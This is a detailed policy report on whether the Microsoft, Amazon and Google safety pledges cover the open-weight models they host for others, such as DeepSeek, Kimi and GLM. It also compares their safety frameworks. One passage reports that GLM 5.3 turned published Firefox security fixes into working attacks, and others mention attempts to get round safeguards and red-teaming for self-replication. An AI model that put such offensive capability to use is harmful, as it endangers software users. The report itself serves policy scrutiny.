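# Whether the AI safety pledges of Microsoft, Amazon and Google cover the open-weight models they host for others

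## How the large clouds serve other companies' open-weight models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, the industry's term for the largest cloud-computing companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet. All three develop their own AI models, such as Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova, and have signed two sets of voluntary safety pledges. Seven AI companies made the first set, the White House commitments, to the US government in July 2023. The UK and South Korea announced the second, the Seoul commitments (formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments), in May 2024.

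The three companies also sell access to models that they did not develop. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama from the American company Meta, several models from the French company Mistral, and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. To judge whether a safety pledge by Google covers a Chinese model that Google only runs, one has to know what running the model involves and who else takes part.

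### Open weights

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Some developers, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights private and can therefore decide which companies run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then run the model, subject to a licence. Amazon says such a model appeals to customers because they can see the weights and have more room to customise it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. That licence lets people use, change and resell the work with almost no conditions.

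A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. It can sue anyone who breaks the licence, and it can release a safer version later, but it cannot make anyone switch. It does not see the prompts people send to the copies and cannot suspend a user.

A host is a company that runs a model on its own machines and lets others use it. It has the control that the developer gave up, but only over those machines. The host chooses which models to offer, opens and closes accounts, and can put a filter between the user and the model. It can also require customers to get approval before they use a model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 list a version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity work that only approved customers can use. No technical barrier prevents a host from requiring the same approval for another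 developer's model. But if a host withdraws an open-weight model, it removes the model only from its own cloud, and the weights stay on the internet.

Hosts matter because these models are free to download but expensive to run. Nardini and Bhagwat (2025) told Google's cloud customers in *Build with more flexibility* that DeepSeek R1 can need eight H200 AI chips. Microsoft's catalogue page *FW-Kimi-K2.6* lists Kimi K2.6 as having a trillion parameters, so its weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Few organisations own such machines, so most that want to use these models will rent the machines or pay a host.

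### How a model reaches a customer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell models through cloud services, some of which have recently changed names. Microsoft's service is Microsoft Foundry, which was called Azure AI Foundry, after the company's Azure cloud, until January 2026, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Foundry*. Amazon's is Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google turned its Vertex AI service into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at a conference in 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). The platform's model catalogue is still called Model Garden.

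The simplest route is a managed API, or model as a service. The cloud company runs the model on its own processors, and the customer's software sends it text and gets an answer. The customer never handles the weights and usually pays by the token, a short piece of text. Google's managed open models and Bedrock's "fully managed" ones work this way. So do the Foundry models "sold directly by Azure". Microsoft says in its catalogue overview that it hosts, supports and sells these models under its own Product Terms.

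On this route, every prompt and answer passes through the cloud company's machines, and the model's developer sees none of them. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* calls the company the "data processor", meaning that it handles the text on the customer's behalf, and promises not to share the text with the model's provider. Google Cloud promises not to share prompts or responses with any third party, and this covers open models. AWS makes a similar promise about model providers. Customers who worry about sending business data to a Chinese developer will welcome this. It also means that only Amazon and the customer can look for misuse of Kimi on Bedrock, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, can't see the prompts or answers.

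The cloud company can also cut off access by closing an account or removing the model from its catalogue. In an entry for 11 November 2026, Google Cloud refers to enforcement actions that can affect a customer's whole project after policy violations, though that entry concerns Gemini and the video model Veo, both Google's own. On Foundry, a customer's administrators can also block their own staff from deploying particular models.

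AWS's *Custom Model Import* also lets customers load a model they have altered elsewhere into Bedrock and use it like the other models there. Amazon then runs weights that it did not choose and that the original developer may never have seen. However, customers who fine-tune a model through Microsoft's serverless API, its term for a managed API, cannot download the result, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. A derivative of a freely available model can therefore exist only in Microsoft's cloud.

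A partner may sell the model instead, and Foundry has two different arrangements for this. In the older one, the model's provider sets the price and licence terms and sells through Microsoft's marketplace, but Microsoft still runs the model on its own machines. Microsoft processes the prompts and does not share them with the provider, though it may pass on the customer's contact details and volume of use. Microsoft can stop serving the model, and the provider can choose the countries where it is offered. For safety purposes, this is close to a managed API that Microsoft sells itself, since Microsoft handles the traffic between the user and the model in both cases.

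A model's sales category is a poor guide to who developed it or who runs it. In mid-2025 Microsoft sold Llama 4 Maverick and one version of Llama 3.3 directly, but left the rest of the Llama family in the category "partners and community", along with most of its own Phi models. That category makes up the vast majority of the Foundry catalogue.

The newer arrangement adds a second host, Fireworks AI, which specialises in running open models. Since 2026, Foundry customers have been able to order its service from inside Microsoft's portal. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft supplies the purchasing, identity checks, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and the computing capacity. In the terms for Kimi K2.6 on this route, Microsoft warns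 that customer data will leave its systems, so both companies handle the traffic. Either can end the service, Fireworks by switching off the model and Microsoft by closing the customer's subscription. In its documentation for the service, Microsoft also disclaims any evaluation of these models' safety.

But Microsoft also sells Kimi K2.6 directly, and advertises on the model's page, *Kimi K2.6*, that there are no "third-party dependencies". Foundry customers can choose between two catalogue entries for the same model, each with a different host.

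In self-deployment, the customer rents machines from the cloud company and runs the model on them. Microsoft calls its version managed compute and offers four families of AI processor. It charges per hour of computing for this service and per token for its managed API. Amazon describes Bedrock Marketplace as a way to run models on "self-managed infrastructure", and Google's customers can deploy models from Model Garden. The cloud company still owns the hardware, but the prompts go to a machine that the customer administers. Microsoft warns that it does not scan every model in its catalogue for flaws that could leak data.

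The cloud company can stop the model by ending the rental, but a customer who has the weights can restart it on another company's machines the same day. Someone who rents a plain server and downloads the weights from a public site does not need the cloud's model catalogue, and the cloud company may not know that the server runs a language model.

### DeepSeek R1 in 2025

Moneypenny (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry Models*, dates Microsoft's managed API for other companies' models to its Ignite conference in late 2023, a few months after the first pledge, the White House commitments. The first partner was Meta, with Llama. The catalogue passed 1,800 models in 2024 and 10,000 by May 2025.

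The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, in January 2025, and it entered these catalogues the same month. Microsoft offered it as a managed API on 29 January. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) said that the model had undergone safety testing. From 30 January, AWS customers could run R1 themselves through Bedrock Marketplace, or use Custom Model Import for its "distilled" versions, smaller Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

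AWS added a managed API in March, after thousands of customers had deployed the models, and called itself the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a "fully managed, generally available model". Microsoft had released its version more than a month earlier, so AWS's claim presumably depends on "generally available", the industry's term for a service that is no longer in trial. Google was the last of the three to offer a managed API for R1, which Nardini and Bhagwat announced on 17 July 2025. They noted that Google had given the service no outbound internet access, to protect customers' data.

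### The catalogues in late 2026

By late 2026 all three clouds offered most of the well-known open-weight families. Microsoft advertised more than 11,000 models of all kinds on its catalogue page in November. Google's Model Garden had over 200 earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026).

Amazon adds new models in batches. In December 2025 it added 18, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) called its largest expansion to date. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced six more on 10 February 2026. Google Cloud added GLM 5.2 on 24 August 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 14 October, and an updated version of the DeepSeek model on 16 November. All three began as public previews, Google's term for a trial release.

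The lists below come from the November 2026 version of AWS's *Models at a glance* and Google Cloud's October list of managed open models. For Microsoft, they come from the Fireworks list and the list of directly sold models, both from May 2026, and a September price list. The versions given for Meta's and Mistral's models come from the mid-2025 list, although both companies were still in the catalogue in November 2026.

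| Developer | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | R1; V3.1 and V3.2 through Fireworks | R1, V3.1, V3.2 | R1, V3.1, V3.2, V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code; K3 through Fireworks | Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K3 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM 4.7 and 5 through Fireworks | GLM 4.7, 4.7 Flash, 5, 5.3 | GLM 4.7, 5, 5.2 |
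| Alibaba | Two Qwen3.5 models through Fireworks | Seven Qwen3 models | Four Qwen3 models |
| Meta | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Llama 3 to 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout |
| Mistral | Mistral Nemo (2025) | Mistral Large 3, Ministral 3 and others | None on the managed open-model list |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b |

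Kimi K3 is a good test case because Amazon, Microsoft and Google signed the same pledges but differ in how customers can use the model on their clouds. Amazon runs it as a managed API. The only Microsoft route TechNode reported is through Fireworks, another company, which operates the model. Google's October list does not include a managed version, but a customer could still run the weights on rented Google machines.

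### What "covered" can mean

Someone who asks whether the pledges cover Kimi K3 on Bedrock may be asking whether the text of the White House or Seoul commitments includes a model that a signatory hosts but did not develop.

Amazon's own rules may differ from its pledge in whether they cover the open-weight models it hosts for others. Each company has written policies to carry out its promises, including a safety framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks and decides whether to release them. These policies can be wider than the pledge, if the company applies them to everything it sells, or narrower, if it applies them only to first-party models, those it developed itself.

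The question may instead be whether the model has safeguards in practice: whether anyone tested it before listing it, whether a filter checks the prompts, and whether anyone would notice a customer using it to plan an attack. These safeguards can exist where no pledge applies, because a cloud company has commercial reasons to filter and monitor, but the company could then drop them without breaking a promise. They can also be missing where a pledge does apply, if the customer has turned the filter off or runs the model on a rented machine that the cloud company does not monitor.

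## What the White House and Seoul texts say about models made by others

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments contain the word "host", so whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google has promised anything about DeepSeek or Kimi depends on more general words. The main difficulties are the phrase "current industry frontier" in the White House text and the words "their" and "deploy" in the Seoul text.

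### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House commitments: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). Their text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains a clause on scope followed by eight numbered commitments.

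Under that clause, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Such a model has to be more powerful than any already released, and the drafters listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of released models. Signatories had developed all five and kept their weights private.

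The clause depends only on how powerful a model is relative to the frontier, so it does not exclude a hosted model merely because another company trained it. But it does not specify when to measure the frontier, and depending on the date chosen, the pledge covers nearly every strong model on sale today or almost none.

"Current" could mean July 2023, since the drafters' examples were leading models of that month and they gave no procedure for updating the list. On that reading, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals, and DeepSeek R1 exceeds it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It found that a publicly available closed model first reached R1's score in September 2024, 130 days before R1's release. R1 therefore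 scored higher than every closed model on sale in July 2023, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 score higher still.

"Current" could also mean current when a company releases a model. People normally use "industry frontier" to mean something that changes over time. A fixed threshold would be odd, because as small models improve, the companies would eventually have to run a full set of tests and publish a report for a model that runs on a phone.

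If the frontier moves, a model that trails the leaders is never in scope, however capable it becomes. Even a leading open-weight model can fall out of scope, because the cloud company usually lists it after the developer has published the weights. By then it is one of the "currently released models", so it cannot be more powerful than all of them. Suppose that Moonshot AI published a model stronger than every closed one. Moonshot could have tested it as a new frontier model before release, but Amazon, listing it a week later, could say that it no longer exceeded the frontier.

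In September 2023, two months after the first pledge, the White House published a second version for eight more companies. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at the most advanced model that the signing company has itself produced. This threshold is much lower for a company with weak models of its own, and a stronger model from another developer would exceed it. The text also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing an AI system. A host could rely on that sentence to claim a lighter duty than a developer's. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed the July text, which has neither provision.

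### What the eight commitments would require of a host

Five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "in scope", so they apply only to models that meet the frontier test. Two of these five would require real work from a host. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The testers are to look at weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and bias. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new release, including safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial tests.

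Both promises depend on what counts as a release. DeepSeek had already released R1's weights when Microsoft added the model to its catalogue, so Microsoft launched a new service but not a new model. The introduction to the White House's July text favours counting the service, since it gives companies a duty to ensure products are safe before the public can use them, and a managed API that Microsoft sells under its own terms is a Microsoft product. But the same introduction places the obligation on "the companies developing these pioneering technologies", and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, likewise refers to companies developing the technology. Microsoft did not start selling open-weight models such as Llama through a managed API until late 2023, so the drafters may not have thought about hosts of such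 models.

The other three limited commitments have less to do with hosted language models. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights, but an open-weight model's weights are already public. They promised rewards for people who report flaws in systems within scope, which a host could offer for its own service. They also promised watermarks or similar marks for audio and images from "their publicly available systems", which could apply to a hosted image generator but not to a text-only model.

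Three commitments mention no particular model, so they apply however the frontier is measured. The companies promised to share information about risks, to prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. None of this obliges a company to test, report on or withhold any model. The information-sharing promise is the most relevant to hosting, because it covers attempts to get round safeguards, and only the cloud company and its customer can see such attempts on a managed API. But the companies promised only to set up or join a forum that develops shared standards and "can" help them share information, and did not promise to report each attempt.

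The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause has no end date and does not depend on who is president. The drafters did not specify whose regulations would count, so companies could disagree about whether a European law would end a pledge made in Washington or only an American law would.

### The Seoul commitments

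Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The pledge has no end date, but a signatory may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

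The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

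This last promise has the largest consequences for hosting. If it covers hosted models, a cloud company that judges Kimi too dangerous by its own thresholds has to keep Kimi out of its catalogue. If it covers only models the company makes itself, the company can go on selling Kimi without breaking the promise.

The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They gave no date and named no models, so the threshold almost certainly rises as models improve. It is also slightly lower than the White House threshold, because a model can qualify by matching the most advanced models without exceeding them.

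The definition is still ambiguous. "The most advanced models" could mean the top half-dozen or only the few tied for first place. "Capabilities" could mean overall ability or each ability separately, in which case a model might count as frontier AI in coding but not in biology. The signatories also did not say whether a company should measure a model only once, when it first sells it, or again as better models appear.

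### Whose models are "their" models

On the narrow reading, a signatory's frontier models are the ones it developed. Google would have promised to assess Gemini but promised nothing about the DeepSeek models it runs. Much of the wording fits this reading. The signatories repeatedly paired "develop" with "deploy", as two stages in one company's work on one model. They also promised to secure unreleased weights and to assess risks before and during training, when a host usually has no access to the model.

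Some people who welcomed the pledge also described it as one for developers. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Tom Lue, general counsel of Google DeepMind, said the commitments would help establish best practices "among leading developers". Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, said the commitments hold frontier developers accountable for the risks of their most powerful systems.

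On the broad reading, a company deploys a model when it sells access to it, and that service is one of the company's systems. "Their" can refer to the company that sells the service as well as the one that made the model, just as an airline's planes are the ones it flies, even though Boeing or Airbus built them.

The word "systems" supports the broad reading. The signatories wrote "models and systems" or "model or system" throughout, without defining either word. In ordinary technical use, a system is a model together with the software around it, such as filters and user accounts. DeepSeek trained R1, but Microsoft built and runs the service through which Azure customers use it, so R1 can be DeepSeek's model and still be part of Microsoft's system.

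The references to training are also a weaker objection than they seem. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and added "as appropriate" only for assessments before and during training. A company that hosts a model it did not train could skip the assessments tied to training and still do the rest.

The signatories left out "their" in several places, though most readers would infer it in two of them. They promised to set thresholds for the severe risks of "a model or system", without specifying whose, but this follows a promise about the risks of "their frontier models or systems". They also promised not to develop or deploy "a model or system" that is too dangerous. Read alone, this would bar a company from deploying a dangerous model it had not developed, but it comes at the end of a paragraph on what a company does if "their model or system" poses too much risk. The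 signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, which nearly restates the eight White House commitments and begins with red-teaming of "frontier AI models and systems", whoever made them. That list is too general to settle alone whether the pledges cover models made by others.

"Deploy" is harder to interpret, because the cloud companies use the word in more than one way. Microsoft (2026) began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, through Fireworks AI on 10 November, and wrote that Foundry "handles enterprise deployment and governance". Microsoft thus described its own part as deployment even though another company ran the model. Elsewhere in Foundry, however, the customer deploys a model by choosing it from the catalogue and creating an endpoint, an address to which software can send requests. Microsoft could therefore argue that it supplies the model and the customer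 deploys it.

That defence works well for self-deployment, where the customer administers the machine, but badly for a managed API, which the cloud company runs and sells itself. Microsoft (2026) has sold Kimi K3.1 Pro this way since 5 November, at $2.30 per million input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens. That is 15 per cent more than Moonshot's own prices of $2 and $10 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Amazon also earns revenue from each use of Kimi K3 on Bedrock, which it shares with Moonshot, as Lü (2026) reported in September in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. Most people outside the industry would readily say that a company has deployed a model if it runs the model and charges for every request.

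Most signatories probably had the narrow reading in mind in May 2024. They were companies that trained models, and they wrote about training, weights and their own thresholds. But the wording requires only that a system be "theirs" and that they deploy it, and a managed API meets both conditions fairly easily. The signatories could have excluded other companies' models in a few words, or included them by naming hosts, as some other pledges did. They did neither, although by then Microsoft had been selling Llama as a managed API for about half a year.

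### How far open-weight models trail

Even on the broad reading, the Seoul commitments cover a hosted model only if it counts as frontier AI, which depends on how close open-weight models come to the best closed ones.

The overall gap between open-weight and closed models was about three months in December 2026. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337 on 3 December, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. For other major open-weight models, the gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

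Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, put the average gap from January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. A company that wanted to show that a hosted model was not frontier AI could choose the private tests, since they show a larger gap.

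The gap in cybersecurity is wider than Raschka's overall figure. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for such work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has also found closed models consistently ahead in its own cyber tests, with gaps of up to ten months through most of 2025.

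These figures measure the lag in days, which does not show how far ahead the leaders are now. If no closed model has improved since Fable 5.1, an open-weight model that reaches the same score two months later has caught up completely. Something close to this happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot opened it to users on 23 October, it scored 55 on the main Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it, with 58, according to Willison. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Microsoft listed the model the next day. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of it on Raschka's index.

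So a hosted model may count as frontier AI when a cloud company lists it and stop counting a month later, even though the model has not changed. It makes sense to apply the definition before listing, since the signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. But a company that waits a few months to list a strong open-weight model could then say the model no longer qualifies.

How close a model is to the frontier also has little to do with how dangerous it is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report of 29 October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Amazon sells GLM 5.3 on Bedrock. Because the model is half a year behind the leaders in this field, Amazon could argue that it is not frontier AI and that the promise about intolerable risks does not apply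 to it. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments concern severe harm, which does not become less severe when another company releases a better model. Yet under the definition of frontier AI, older models drop out of the pledge as newer ones appear.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro under each reading

The table shows what each reading would mean for two models that Microsoft has sold through its own managed API. The first two rows are based on the assumption that adding a model to a catalogue counts as releasing it.

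| Reading | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House: any model above the frontier of July 2023 | Covered | Covered |
| White House: any model above the frontier of the day | Not covered | Not covered |
| White House: only models the signatory developed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Seoul, narrow: only models the signatory developed | Not covered | Not covered |
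| Seoul, broad: must equal the single best model | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Seoul, broad: must keep up with the leading group | Arguable | Probably covered at listing |

R1 is the harder of the two to place under the Seoul definition. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release, but on Raschka's index R1 was 130 days behind, about twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Microsoft could reasonably have argued in January 2025 that R1 met the definition or that it did not.

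Microsoft's obligations for Kimi K3.1 Pro depend on how the two pledges are read. If "frontier" in the White House pledge means the frontier as of July 2023, then on listing the model Microsoft had to have it red-teamed and publish a report on it. If the Seoul commitments cover hosted models that perform about as well as the leading ones, Microsoft had to assess the model against its own risk thresholds before listing it, and not list it if the risks were too high. Under the other readings, neither pledge required Microsoft to do anything specific to this model.

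Amazon developed Ergo, so it is Amazon's model on any reading. But Amazon could argue that Ergo, its best open-weight model, is not frontier AI and that the Seoul commitments therefore do not cover it. When Amazon published the weights on 1 December 2026, Ergo was 175 days behind and scored 323, against 368 for the leader.

### Which developers have signed

One defence of the narrow reading is that the developer knows the model best and can test it before anyone else has it, so the host does not need to repeat the assessment. This defence holds only if the developer has made the same promise.

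Meta, whose Llama models Amazon sells on Bedrock, has signed both pledges. It has promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before it releases the weights, which is the last point at which it can withhold them. OpenAI, which made the open-weight gpt-oss models, has also signed both. Mistral AI and Z.ai, which signed under its older name Zhipu, joined the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen Seoul signatories.

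In February 2025 the UK government added four companies to the Seoul list. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. Microsoft sells open-weight models from Nvidia and MiniMax, so more of the models in its catalogue now come from signatories.

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. On the narrow reading, Microsoft's signature would cover only the models it developed itself, so no company has promised under the commitments to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, before customers use it.

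Signing also does not guarantee that a company will publish a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. They included Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, but not Mistral AI, Zhipu or MiniMax, ten months after the original signatories' deadline. A host that relied on one of these three to do the assessment would have had no published thresholds to check it against.

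### What governments and signatories have said

Neither government made clear, in the documents announcing its pledge, whether the pledge covers models made by others. The White House text and fact sheet do not discuss hosting. The UK government's announcement includes statements from executives at Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind, none of which addresses models made by others. David Zapolsky of Amazon referred to the "development and deployment of frontier AI" without limiting it to Amazon's own, but he was praising the agreement, and it is hard to read his words as a promise about Bedrock's catalogue. When the list of signatories grew in February 2025, MLex asked the UK technology ministry for comment and got no reply.

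Microsoft came closer in January 2025, when it listed R1. BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub* quotes Asha Sharma, a Microsoft vice-president, as writing that businesses could use R1 on Azure while meeting "security, and responsible AI commitments". Sharma did not name the White House or Seoul, and she could just as well have meant the customers' own commitments. Microsoft also reported red-teaming R1, which the White House commitments require for a model in scope, but a company can also do this to reassure its customers. Microsoft's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026 discussed the model's uses and price but did not mention a pledge or safety testing. Microsoft may still have tested the model, but the announcement gives no evidence that it considers itself bound to do so.

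No outside body has the job of deciding whether "their" models include the ones a cloud company hosts, so in practice each company decides for itself. Within days of the first pledge, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the commitments were often broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly done to keep their promises. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each scored at least 60 per cent, while OpenAI came first with 83 and Apple, which joined later, came last with 13. The researchers found the wording so vague in places that it was unclear what a company had to do, and they noted that the government had set up no way to monitor the results. The Seoul signatories promised to report on their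 own progress, and each writes its own safety framework.

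## How Microsoft, Amazon and Google turned the pledges into company rules

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published the safety framework that the Seoul commitments required. The frameworks are more specific than the pledge about which models a company has to test, so they are good evidence of how each company interprets the words "their frontier AI models". Amazon limits its framework to models it developed. Microsoft and Google use a few phrases that could include other companies' models, but both wrote mainly about their own. On the most natural reading, none of the three has to test a model like Kimi K3 under its framework just because it sells access to that model.

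All three companies define their thresholds by capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. METR found such thresholds in every policy it studied. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. These requirements apply to a hosted model only if the company's rule for which models to test includes it.

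### Amazon's framework

Amazon cites the Seoul commitments at the start of its Frontier Model Safety Framework, and the same paragraph twice limits the framework to frontier models "developed by Amazon". Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards if it exceeds a threshold. The matching Seoul promise refers to "a model or system" without specifying who developed it, so Amazon either understood the pledge as covering only its own models or wrote rules for only part of it.

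Amazon set thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and would help materially more than an internet search or other existing tools. It reaches the hacking threshold if a moderately skilled person, with about an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, could use it to discover valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. The AI research threshold is the highest. A model reaches it only if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

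Before Amazon releases a new frontier model, its staff run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most the model can do in these areas. They use benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, the developers add safeguards and test whether they work. The staff report the result to the development team's senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leadership decides whether to launch. Amazon also promised to publish information about these evaluations with each launch, and to retest a deployed model before any major update that could make it more capable.

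Amazon often leaves out "developed by Amazon" and writes only "a model" or "our models". This doesn't widen the framework much, because Amazon repeats the phrase in the list of what the framework requires of its staff. Several of the safeguards also assume that Amazon trained the model. One is screening the training data, which Amazon can't do for Kimi K3 because Moonshot AI chose the data. But Amazon could filter Kimi's prompts and answers, which is another safeguard on the list.

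Amazon sells GLM 5.3, the Z.ai model that turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. That ability does not by itself meet Amazon's hacking threshold, which requires a model to help discover new flaws. But if an Amazon frontier model could do the same, Amazon's framework would require the company to test how much further the model's abilities went. The framework does not require this test for GLM 5.3 because Z.ai developed it.

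Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. It does not appear to have published a new version in 2026, which is consistent with the promise if it reviewed the text and saw no need to change it. Meanwhile, it kept adding other companies' open-weight models to Bedrock.

### Microsoft's framework in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft tests models in two stages. The first is a screening test, called a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment for specific dangers. Microsoft rates the model's risk for each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and it may deploy the model only if every rating is medium or low once safeguards are in place. Executives responsible for AI governance make the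 final decision.

Microsoft could easily run the screening test on a hosted model, since the test only involves sending the model questions and scoring the answers. It is less clear whether Microsoft has promised to do so, and the answer may have changed when it revised the framework in February 2026.

The original version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), required the screening test for any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that the company "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities". It also required the test for any model whose pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It did not require Microsoft to be the model's developer. Read literally, the rule covered a third-party model if Microsoft expected that it might have frontier capabilities.

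But Microsoft defined frontier capabilities strictly. A model had to make a "significant jump" beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or outperform the frontier in most of them, so a model that only matched the leading models did not qualify. Neither DeepSeek R1 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook the best closed model, so the 2025 rule would probably have excluded both, unless Microsoft had expected one of them to perform better than it did.

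Microsoft changed which models it screens in the 2026 edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It now screens "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives the EU AI Act and two state laws, in California and New York, as examples. It also screens any model, its own or a third party's, after substantially fine-tuning it. Microsoft explains in the change log that it wanted to align the framework's scope with regulation.

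The legal trigger can be read broadly because it does not depend on who developed the model. These laws place most duties on developers, but a model can be in scope whoever sells it. If the EU's rules for the most capable models apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one could argue that Microsoft has to screen it before selling it. On this reading, the 2026 version would cover more hosted models than the 2025 version, because a model can fall under a law without outperforming the frontier.

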